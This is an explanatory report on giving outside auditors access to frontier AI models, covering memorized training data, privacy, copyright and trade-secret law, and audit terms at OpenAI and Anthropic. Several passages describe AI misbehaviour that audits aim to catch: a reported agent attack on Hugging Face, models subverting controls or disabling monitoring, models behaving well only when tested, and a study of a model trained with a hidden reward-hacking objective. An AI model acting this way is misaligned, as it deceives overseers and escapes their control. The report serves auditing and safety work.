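The curvature edit generalized far better to text that nobody had listed, but it also damaged some abilities. The model kept 95% to 106% of its original score on logical reasoning, but only 74% to 86% on recalling facts and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one example, it set out a word problem correctly and then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall of rare facts fell most. Accuracy on naming companies' chief executives dropped by 78%, while accuracy on common facts hardly changed.

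Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed memorized text completely, and they expect some of it to return after further training. That is a serious weakness if the auditor is allowed to fine-tune the model.

### Auditing an altered copy

Deduplication and private training change the model that customers use, so an auditor can test that same model. A developer who edits the model after training could instead deploy the original and give the auditor the cleaned copy. The auditor would then be testing a different model from the one in use.

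Differences between the edited copy and the deployed model could affect the audit's most important findings. An edit that removes rare facts may remove details of how to make a weapon along with people's addresses, and the auditor would then underestimate the danger of the deployed model. Damage to arithmetic could make the copy worse at planning an attack or writing code. A dishonest developer could also remove evidence of misbehavior and call it a privacy measure.

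Deploying the cleaned copy avoids the problem and also protects customers' data. If the developer refuses because the copy performs too badly, the refusal is good evidence that the two models differ in ways relevant to the audit.

Otherwise the developer has to show that the original and edited models behave alike, for example by running both on the same text and comparing their predictions. Merullo and colleagues compared how the two models ranked the ten most likely next tokens, using a score where 1 means identical rankings. A high average score can hide large changes in particular areas. The curvature edit scored 0.91, even though the model had lost about a third of its mathematical ability. BalancedSubnet scored 0.97 but produced mostly nonsense when it detected memorized text.

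Comparing the models on the audit's own tests is more useful. The auditor could send the same prompts to the copy and the deployed model and look for differences in dangerous answers, refusals and deception. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no disagreement, the auditor can be 95% confident that the models disagree on fewer than about 0.1% of prompts of that kind. The models might still behave differently on other kinds of prompts.

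A cleaned copy can match the original model's outputs but still differ from it internally. To check for this in white-box tests, the developer could run the auditor's analysis on the original model on a remote server and return only the scores, which the auditor would compare with the copy's. Nobody appears to have published a study of how well findings from a cleaned copy carry over to the original, so an auditor should treat agreement on a few tests as limited evidence.

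### Measuring leakage with canaries

Before giving anyone access, developers can measure how much a model leaks by planting artificial passages, called canaries, in its training data. A developer might invent several thousand patient notes, flip a coin for each, and add only those that come up heads to the training data. Because the included and excluded notes come from the same source, comparing them avoids the flaw that made many published membership tests unreliable. The developer can also show the notes to the auditor, since they contain no real person's private information.

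The developer can use canaries, notes planted in the training data, to measure how much exposure the auditor's access adds. The developer runs the best available attack twice, first with a customer's access and then with the access the auditor has requested. If the first attack finds 2% of the planted notes at a 0.1% false positive rate and the second finds 5% at the same rate, the auditor's access adds three percentage points. The developer can repeat the test after unlearning, four-bit rounding or fine-tuning to see whether the protection survives.

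The same results can test a claim of differential privacy. Rearranging the earlier bound gives

ε ≥ log[(TPR − δ) / FPR].

If an attack finds 10% of canaries at a 1% false positive rate, and there are enough canaries to rule out chance, then ε must be at least about 2.3, so a developer that claimed 2 has made a mistake. A weak attack gives a much looser lower bound. In one experiment by Erlingsson and colleagues on a simple classifier, theory guaranteed an ε of at most 10, while attacks showed only that it was at least 0.04, so the true value could have been anywhere in between.

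Canaries need to resemble the data they stand in for. A random string may be easier or harder to memorize than a real medical note, and developers can learn little from a note planted once about how well the model memorizes one that appears ten times. They should therefore plant canaries in several formats and with different numbers of copies, after deduplication so that the filter doesn't delete them. They also have to plan ahead, because canaries added after pretraining can measure leakage only from later stages such as fine-tuning.

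## Data protection, copyright and secrecy law in an audit

Even after filtering, deduplication and unlearning, a developer can rarely show that its model has memorized nothing. An auditor who receives the weights may therefore also receive private facts, copyrighted works and business secrets. Different rules apply to this transfer under privacy, copyright and trade secret law, and how they apply can depend on what the model has memorized.

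### When a model contains personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It does not cover anonymous information, so it does not restrict handing over the weights of an anonymous model. If the model is not anonymous, handing over its weights discloses personal data, and both the developer and the auditor need a legal basis for it.

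The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, published a test for anonymity in its December 2024 *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Under this test, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" chance both of extracting anyone's data directly from it and of obtaining such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology.

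The board lists attacks that developers could test for: membership inference, attribute inference (working out a missing fact about a person), exfiltration, recitation of training text, model inversion and reconstruction. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attack tested. A developer that cannot document its claim that a model is anonymous may be in breach of the GDPR for that reason alone.

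The board wants regulators to consider people with direct access to the model, and it recognizes in the opinion that measures such as output controls may do nothing to stop them. It also accepts that a model only employees can use may need less testing than a public one. A developer that tested its model with only employees in mind would therefore have to reconsider that testing before giving the weights to an outsider.

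Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view five months earlier in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), arguing that language models store no personal data. The name "Mia Müller" enters a model as fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training records only how the fragments tend to follow one another. Unlike an IP address or a vehicle number, a fragment does not point to a particular person or their property. On this view, keeping a model on a server is not processing personal data, and a developer's unlawful training does not make it unlawful for others to use the model. The GDPR still applies to what people type into the model and what comes out.

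The argument about fragments is unconvincing for memorized text. If a model reliably completes a person's name with their home address, it has stored the address in the sense that matters to that person. Storing the address as numbers doesn't change this, because ordinary computer files also store text as numbers.

Hamburg's argument about effort is stronger. EU courts disregard ways of identifying someone that are illegal or take disproportionate effort, and the authority thought extraction attacks might be both. An attacker needs expertise and usually needs the original training data to tell a memorized fact from an invented one. But researchers had already recovered email addresses from GPT-3.5 for less than $20. The argument is even weaker for auditors, who have the expertise and may have the developer's permission to attack the model.

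Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI, 2025) also disagrees with Hamburg, stating in a press release announcing a consultation on AI models that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) takes the middle position that a model contains only the few pieces of personal data it memorized because they occurred often, and that the right prompt is needed to retrieve them. This mostly matches the technical evidence, except that a model can also memorize something it saw once. The EDPB's opinion guides regulators but does not bind courts.

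### The same data in different hands

In September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) confirmed in EDPS v SRB that information can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It replaced the writers' names with codes and sent some of the comments to Deloitte, an auditing firm it had hired to do a valuation. Some of the writers complained that nobody had told them their comments would be shared with Deloitte.

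According to the press release on the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), such coding can prevent a recipient from identifying the writers, depending on the circumstances. The comments would then not be personal data for that recipient. But the agency knew who the writers were, so it had to tell them about recipients when it collected the comments, whether or not Deloitte could later identify them. The court sent the case back to a lower court. Its judgment applied the privacy regulation for EU institutions, but Clifford Chance (2025), a law firm, points out that the GDPR defines personal data in the same way.

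The ruling is of limited help with model weights because Deloitte had comments without names, while memorized text often includes the name, the address or both. An auditor who extracts a patient's name and diagnosis doesn't need a separate key to identify the patient. The ruling helps more if the developer replaced names with codes before training, or if the auditor's access makes recovering any text impractical.

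The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) apply the court's approach in more detail. They are a draft, and Inside Privacy (2026) gives October 30, 2026 as the end of the public consultation, so the final version may differ. Several of the draft rules would make it hard for a developer to argue that an auditor's copy of the weights is anonymous:

- A contract that forbids identifying people does not count as a legal prohibition. It can support technical protections but not replace them.
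- The board warns against relying on a recipient's lack of motivation, because motives change and people can be identified by accident.
- If the recipient could easily hire someone to carry out an attack, the attack counts as one of the recipient's own means.
- If the recipient is likely to pass the data to someone who can identify the people in it, the data are personal for both.

The board also recommends reassessing anonymous data periodically, since methods of identification improve. An auditor who keeps the weights for five years has to consider attacks invented after the audit began.

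Applied to the kinds of access described earlier, these rules would probably work out as follows.

| What the auditor receives | Is it personal data in the auditor's hands? |
|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Yes, unless good tests show that extraction is very unlikely |
| Activations from real conversations | Yes, if the auditor could recover the text and it identifies someone |
| Answers to the auditor's own prompts | Only answers with information about a real person |
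| One accuracy score from thousands of users | No, unless the auditor can combine it with other results to isolate someone |

### Whether the auditor is a controller or a processor

The GDPR gives most duties to the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data. A processor uses the data on a controller's behalf. In one EDPB example, a retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis. The agency is a processor, so the records are personal data for it whenever they are for the retailer. In another, a hospital sends coded patient records to an independent research institute. The institute chooses its own purposes and methods, so whether the records are personal data for it depends on whom the institute itself could identify.

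A safety auditor that only runs tests specified by the developer is probably a processor, while one that decides what to investigate and which data it needs is probably a controller. In older guidance, the board treats an accounting firm as a controller when it audits a client's books without detailed instructions, and independent safety audits are similar. A developer and an auditor that plan the tests together could be joint controllers.

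Processors have a simpler legal position than controllers. They need a contract that limits them to the controller's instructions, and they must delete or return the data when the audit ends. But an independent auditor decides for itself what to examine, rather than following the developer's instructions, which makes it more likely to have a controller's duties.

A private auditor that is a controller would usually rely on "legitimate interests" as its legal basis. It needs a lawful and specific purpose, such as checking whether a model deceives its users. It also has to show that no less intrusive method would do, and that the interests of the people in the data don't outweigh its own. Research on audit methods can help show what access is necessary. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to carry out three kinds of audit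 with different amounts of access, data and computing power. More data and computation helped more than deeper access in estimating how differently a model treats two groups, but access to internal values was decisive in detecting manipulated answers. An auditor could therefore justify asking for activations more easily when looking for manipulated answers than when comparing how a model treats two groups.

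Health records and other sensitive data also need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR, so a legitimate interest alone would not entitle an auditor to see patients' notes. The EDPB's opinion does not examine this requirement.

The auditor may also have to check how the developer obtained its training data. The EDPB expects a company that deploys someone else's model to check whether the developer trained it unlawfully, for example by asking whether the data came from a breach or whether a regulator has found a violation. The EDPB doesn't discuss auditors, but an auditor that takes a copy of the weights as a controller is in a similar position. Regulators can order a developer to erase a dataset or a model, and the auditor might then have to delete its copy too.

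After the SRB ruling, a developer that collects conversations should tell users at the time of collection that auditors may receive them, even if it plans to remove the names first. If the auditor is outside Europe, the GDPR's rules on international transfers also apply. The EDPB treats remote access from abroad as a transfer, so these rules apply even when personal data stays on a European server and an auditor in the United States can read it.

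### Whether memorized works are copies

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich gave different answers to whether a trained model contains copies of the works it learned from.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT reproduced much of the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. On November 11, the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics. Although the lyrics existed only as probabilities spread across the weights, the court counted them as copies because a prompt could bring them back. It ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex. German law, following an EU directive, has a text and data mining exception that lets people copy works to analyse them. The court decided that this exception does not cover memorizing the works in a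 model. The judgment could still be appealed when the court issued it.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had rejected most of a lawsuit by the photo agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it could not show that any of it took place in Britain, but it still argued that bringing the model into the country amounted to importing an infringing copy. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as model weights, can be an infringing copy. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not one, because it does not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. In December 2025, she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

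The two rulings rest on different facts as well as different laws. GEMA showed that the models recited the lyrics, while Getty did not argue that its photographs were stored in the weights. An English court might decide differently about a language model from which researchers have extracted almost all of a *Harry Potter* novel. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a model contains copies only of works it memorized, which for most models is a small share of the training data.

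If the Munich ruling stands, sending the weights to an auditor in Germany creates new copies of every memorized work. The developer may already be liable for its own copy, so the audit may not add much to its liability. But the auditor could become liable too, and would need permission or an exception. Exceptions exist for scientific research and for official proceedings, but a commercial audit might fit neither. In England, the Getty ruling suggests that an auditor can lawfully hold the weights of a model that does not store protected works.

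Remote access reduces this risk because the auditor never copies the model. However, the auditor can still copy a work by saving a model output that reproduces it.

### How trade secrets survive an audit

Post-training examples, data filters and training methods can be trade secrets. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act set similar conditions for protection. The information must be secret, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

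Neither law lists the steps, because what is reasonable depends on the circumstances. For an audit, reasonable steps would probably include a confidentiality agreement, access for named people only, a log of what those people opened, and a duty to delete or return everything. A developer that normally keeps a dataset on a locked-down server would find it hard to defend emailing the whole file to an auditor.

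Sharing a trade secret in confidence does not end its protection, because neither EU nor US law requires absolute secrecy. Under the EU directive, information counts as secret if it is not generally known or readily accessible to people who work with that kind of information. Telling five auditors who have promised confidentiality does not make it generally known or readily accessible. But the auditors must promise confidentiality before they receive the information. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that owners lose their right in a trade secret if they disclose it to people who have no duty to protect it.

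The same attack can be lawful for a customer and unlawful for an auditor. Both laws generally allow reverse engineering, or studying a product to find out how it works, but the EU directive doesn't allow it for anyone with a valid legal duty not to do it. Someone who downloads an open model and extracts its post-training examples may be acting lawfully, subject to the model's licence. An auditor who extracts them after promising not to would be acquiring a trade secret unlawfully. But if any customer can easily extract the examples, the developer may struggle to show that they are secret, and the auditor wouldn't be responsible for that.

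Trade secret law also leaves some room to report wrongdoing. The EU directive protects people who reveal a secret to expose misconduct or illegal activity in the public interest. The US statute protects people who confidentially report a suspected legal violation to an official or a lawyer. An auditor who discovers a dangerous ability in a model that breaks no law may have no protection under the US rule, so the audit contract should state whom the auditor may warn.

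### What European authorities can demand

A private auditor gets only the access the developer agrees to. The European Commission's AI Office, by contrast, has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models since August 2026, under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act. It can do so when the developer's documents are not enough to check compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

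For such an evaluation, the Commission can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights, gradients or training data. Its wording seems broad enough to cover gradients and fine-tuning through a remote interface, but a developer could argue that a copy of the weights is more than an evaluation needs. The Commission must give its reasons and set a deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

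Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act, including the appointed experts, to protect confidential information, such as trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and they must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. If the data includes personal information, the Commission must also follow the privacy regulation that the CJEU applied in the SRB case.

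The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers evaluations by outside experts whom the developer chooses. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. As Charnock and colleagues explain, signatories promise "appropriate" access to the model, but the Code does not specify when each method of access is necessary. Appropriate access may be "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues interpret these as black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively, and suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update. Under their interpretation, a developer could sometimes comply with the Code without exposing any of the model's internal values.

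### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives. Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026, and it went to two House committees the same day. LegiScan lists no later action. The bill would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and would create two kinds of audit.

Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety rules. A developer counts as large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The auditor would have access to all the materials, records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The developer could require the auditor to work on its premises and could restrict note-taking and the copying or removal of materials.

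Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also need ongoing assessments by a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the safety rules themselves are adequate. A developer could impose security measures on the verifier only if they were reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. In its report, the verifier would have to describe any significant limits on its access. Developers that withheld access could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

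Like the AI Act, the bill does not specify whether auditors can have weights, gradients or training data. A verifier would have to argue that access to them is reasonably necessary, and a developer could reply that the verifier does not need a copy of the weights if it can access them through a remote server. The answer might depend on the rules the Commerce Department writes under the bill.

The bill protects confidential material mainly from the public. Developers could remove trade secrets and personal information from the published version of a verifier's report, and material the Commerce Department receives would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The department and the Attorney General could still see the full report and its supporting materials, which the verifier would have to keep for at least five years. If the verifier had saved among those materials a private letter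 that the model recited, the letter would stay in its files for that time.

The bill would also require a developer to report unauthorized access to its weights within 72 hours, but its definition of a reportable incident does not mention training data. Verifiers would be largely immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by the models they assess. That immunity would not cover a lawsuit from someone whose medical records a verifier had leaked.

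## Access terms in current audits and what restrictions cost

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, so auditors in the United States get only the access that developers agree to give them. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed to let outside auditors work in their offices, under published terms that limit the auditors' access.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems. He did so after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, the evaluation nonprofit METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. The table summarizes OpenAI's description of the four organizations' work, which Mowshowitz quotes, and the terms Transluce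 published.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | Problems that arise during training runs | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software |
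| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Outputs sampled from relevant checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior | A few models, including at least one internal-only model, their unedited reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts from training and testing |

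Only Goodfire's work centers on model internals. The other three assessors will learn about training data mainly by reading what OpenAI shows them. The most sensitive part could be the reinforcement learning transcripts, which record both the prompts and the model's attempts. If a developer took some of those prompts from real conversations, an assessor who reads the transcripts will read what users wrote.

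Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on OpenAI's premises, using devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. OpenAI must approve each person and can screen for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce is not accepting payment, and it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

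OpenAI also has some control over publication. It sees Transluce's report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Apollo's terms are similar, but they add that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. They also prevent Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

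Critics say these terms fall well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's team can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

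In December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment to cover "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that this mischaracterized the access OpenAI had initially intended to give (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). The two sides were still in talks as of December 5.

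If Meinke is right, Apollo can't test one of the claims it planned to test, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, because records from one part of one model's training can't settle it. In a memo, Nightingale also called the access insufficient for the claims Apollo was meant to assess. A narrower scope does expose less training data, since Apollo would open fewer files and query fewer checkpoints. But in the reply, as Faisal quotes it, Chen discusses what OpenAI had meant to offer and doesn't defend the limits as a way to protect data.

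### Anthropic's terms and the White House accord

Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Syzov (2026) describes the terms in a Ukrainian report, *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood with Employee-Level Access*. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. The company compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

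Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's publications. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic had wider powers over a report METR published three weeks later, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose which findings depended on redacted material. The two sets of terms may belong to separate agreements, but a reader who knew only the October announcement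 would have expected a much fuller report.

Employee-like access could expose more training data than any of OpenAI's agreements, depending on which data the internal tools can access. An employee who assesses risk may be able to search transcripts and query unreleased checkpoints without asking for permission. If the METR team can do the same, Anthropic relies on its logs and the researchers' discretion, much as it does with its own staff.

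Both companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. A company could keep a promise to hire an auditor while giving that auditor only black-box access.

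### Protecting data that auditors can read

When a developer shows auditors some of its training data, attacks on the model matter only for the data it didn't show them. Apollo, for instance, may see "relevant" training data, but a team member with access to checkpoints could in principle try to extract memorized web text that OpenAI hadn't chosen to show. A developer can log such attempts if they run on its own machines. Protection for the files auditors are allowed to read depends on their duty of confidentiality and on where they can keep copies.

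OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reprints illustrative excerpts from some of the company's earlier agreements with outside testers. These agreements treated everything an unreleased model outputs as confidential, so a tester's duty of confidentiality would cover a private letter that the model reproduced. They also required OpenAI's written approval before a tester published anything, which gave the company more control than Transluce's and Apollo's terms do.

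One of the excerpts ends the duty of confidence two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain secret. That exception would probably cover a company's training methods but not a stranger's medical history, since the medical history's value to the developer doesn't come from being secret. The contract would then protect the company's secrets for longer than it protected the people in the training data. Privacy law may still bind the auditor after two years, but a contract could easily avoid this problem by exempting personal data from the time limit.

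Auditors also have to keep intruders out of their own systems. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. An evaluator that works for several developers is an attractive target because one break-in could expose material from all of them. When auditors work only on the developer's devices, a break-in at the auditor's office exposes little of value.

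Casper and colleagues proposed physical and legal safeguards alongside remote access. For tests that a developer won't allow remotely, auditors could work in a secure room on its premises, where they can run white-box analyses but can't take the weights away. Contracts would make auditors liable for leaks, which the room alone can't prevent because they could still remember details such as a name.

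Companies planning a merger face a similar problem, because each needs facts about the other that it couldn't lawfully use if the deal fell through. They often appoint a clean team, a small group that reads the confidential files and passes only agreed summaries to everyone else. An auditing organization could do the same by letting three people read transcripts while their colleagues work from summaries without names or quotations. Clean team members usually also accept limits on their next job. OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols for embedded assessors.

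A developer can also split an audit between organizations so that no outsider sees everything. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects several assessors to take different parts of a safety case, its structured argument that it manages a risk adequately. OpenAI's stated reason is expertise, but splitting the work also limits how much each assessor learns. However, some problems show up only when someone combines information from different parts of the audit. Suppose one assessor finds an odd pattern in a model's activations and another has read the training examples that caused it. If their contracts forbid them to share information, neither may understand what they have found.

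How much access an audit needs depends on how certain its conclusions must be. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Higher levels tend to expose more data. An auditor who trusts the developer can accept a summary of the training transcripts, but one who has to rule out deception must be able to choose which transcripts to read.

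### Inspection rooms in copyright cases

Courts have already had to arrange for a developer's opponents to read its training data. In September 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors who were suing it, among them Paul Tremblay and Sarah Silverman, filed an agreed inspection protocol with a federal court in California. It let the authors' lawyers and experts examine training data at OpenAI's office in San Francisco under these rules:

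- Visitors sign a confidentiality agreement and a log, and show identification.
- The data sits on a secured computer with no internet connection.
- Visitors may not bring phones, cameras or other recording devices into the room.
- They may take notes, but may not copy any of the training data into them.
- If OpenAI lets them type notes on a computer, they transfer the notes to their own device at the end of the day while an OpenAI representative watches.

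The authors' experts in the lawsuit against OpenAI had a much stronger motive than most auditors to use what they found against the company. If a developer can let a legal opponent search its data under such rules, it's hard to argue that no arrangement would make it safe enough to give a safety auditor access.

The rooms suit reading and searching better than experiments. An expert can search a dataset for a novel's sentences on one isolated computer, but an auditor who wants to compute influence scores over the same dataset needs the developer's computing cluster, and someone has to check the code and the results. The ban on copying would also hinder a safety audit, because the wording of a training example may be the evidence. An auditor could describe the example in general terms or ask the developer to release that passage.

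Auditors who work on a developer's machines risk losing their work. In *The New York Times*' lawsuit against OpenAI, the newspaper's experts searched training data on virtual machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024, the newspaper's lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased programs and search results from one of the machines, after the plaintiffs had spent more than 150 hours on the search. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the folder structure and file names that made it usable. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the plaintiffs had requested. An auditor who can't take copies away should at least have a backup that the developer's staff can't alter.

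The largest difference from a voluntary audit is that a judge supervises the inspection, so a developer that narrows or delays the search has to defend that decision in court. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, but only people within OpenAI's own governance structure can overrule the company.

### What restrictions cost an audit

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a direct test of the value of deep access. The researchers gave a language model a hidden objective and challenged teams who didn't know what it was to find it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training, regardless of what the user wanted. To instill it, the researchers first trained the model on invented documents that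 described errors in reward models, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors, and it began to exploit others that it had only read about.

Three of the four teams that investigated had the weights and the training data, and all three identified the model's objective. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to elicit the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model through an interface and failed to identify the objective.

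This is good evidence that auditors with only black-box access can miss a hidden objective, but weaker evidence about which kind of deeper access they need. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show whether either alone would have been enough. The training data was also unusually helpful, because the invented documents described the errors the model had learned to exploit. In a real case, the cause might be spread across thousands of ordinary-looking examples. With only four teams, the difference could also partly reflect skill or luck.

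The researchers later found that prompting could reveal more than the fourth team had uncovered. The model tended not to reveal its objective when it answered as the assistant, but it revealed more when they had it write the user's side of the conversation. Barbero and colleagues used nearly the same technique to extract post-training data. An interface that always adds the chat template would block both, so a restriction that protects training data can also remove a way to find hidden objectives.

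Not every audit gains from deeper access. Based on Goyal, Cen and Ho's results, a developer whose model is being audited for how it treats two groups could refuse access to activations and raise the auditor's query limit instead, without weakening the audit much. Because the networks they tested were small, the results are a better guide to which tasks need internal access than to how much of it a frontier model would require.

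Limits on which checkpoints an auditor can test may hinder audits more than limits on the depth of access. In its case for embedded evaluators, Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behavior arose much earlier in development. It adds that some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally before release, and that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. An auditor with full white-box access to only the final weights could therefore miss these risks.

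Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) accepts that black-box tests have been useful for a preliminary check, but calls for white-box methods for behavior such as deception. It also points to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well only during tests, running more of them won't reveal the problem. In principle, an auditor could look for signs of evaluation awareness in activations from the auditor's own test prompts. This would expose little training data, because the auditor already knows what those prompts contain.

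Sometimes a wider search exposes less data than a narrow sample. Suppose a training run produces 10 million transcripts, and the model tries to disable its monitoring in 100 of them. If the developer lets an auditor read 20,000 transcripts chosen at random, the chance of seeing even one attempt is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^20,000 ≈ 18%.

If the developer instead runs the auditor's search over all 10 million transcripts and shows only the matches, the auditor might read the 100 real cases and a few hundred false alarms. The audit becomes far more likely to succeed, and the auditor reads about a fiftieth as many transcripts. The search has to be the auditor's own, or at least one the auditor has tested on planted examples. Otherwise, the developer could leave out what it doesn't want anyone to find.

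Some useful reviews need no access to the model at all. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them adversarially to estimate the most harm a malicious user could do. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing OpenAI's methods and results rather than repeating this expensive work, and OpenAI reports that their comments led it to change the final procedure. But a reviewer who sees only the developer's experiments will have trouble finding a danger that the developer never tested for.

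Factors other than access also limit an audit. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A team with employee-like access but too few people may learn less than a larger team with a good remote interface.

### Secrecy and unfavorable findings

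Developers have good reasons to keep some material from auditors and the public. Anthropic says that some of its safety evidence could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It redacted parts of METR's assessment of AI research to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Companies also have duties to users, who didn't agree to let strangers read their conversations.

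Auditors and other critics reply that restrictions adopted for the same reasons can also hide bad news. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) concluded that developers control who gets access and can favor research that poses less of a commercial threat to them. They can prevent a critical report by refusing to approve the project. Some of the current terms could also suppress a finding unintentionally. If Transluce discovers that an internal-only model deceives its overseers, it can tell the board's safety committee but not the public, even if publishing the details would be harmless.

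Redactions matter more when nobody agrees on how to measure a risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field can't develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. A financial auditor can publish a one-page opinion because accountants broadly agree on how to check accounts. There are no settled methods for judging whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, so other researchers need to see the evidence to find mistakes in the reasoning. In METR's assessment, for example, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

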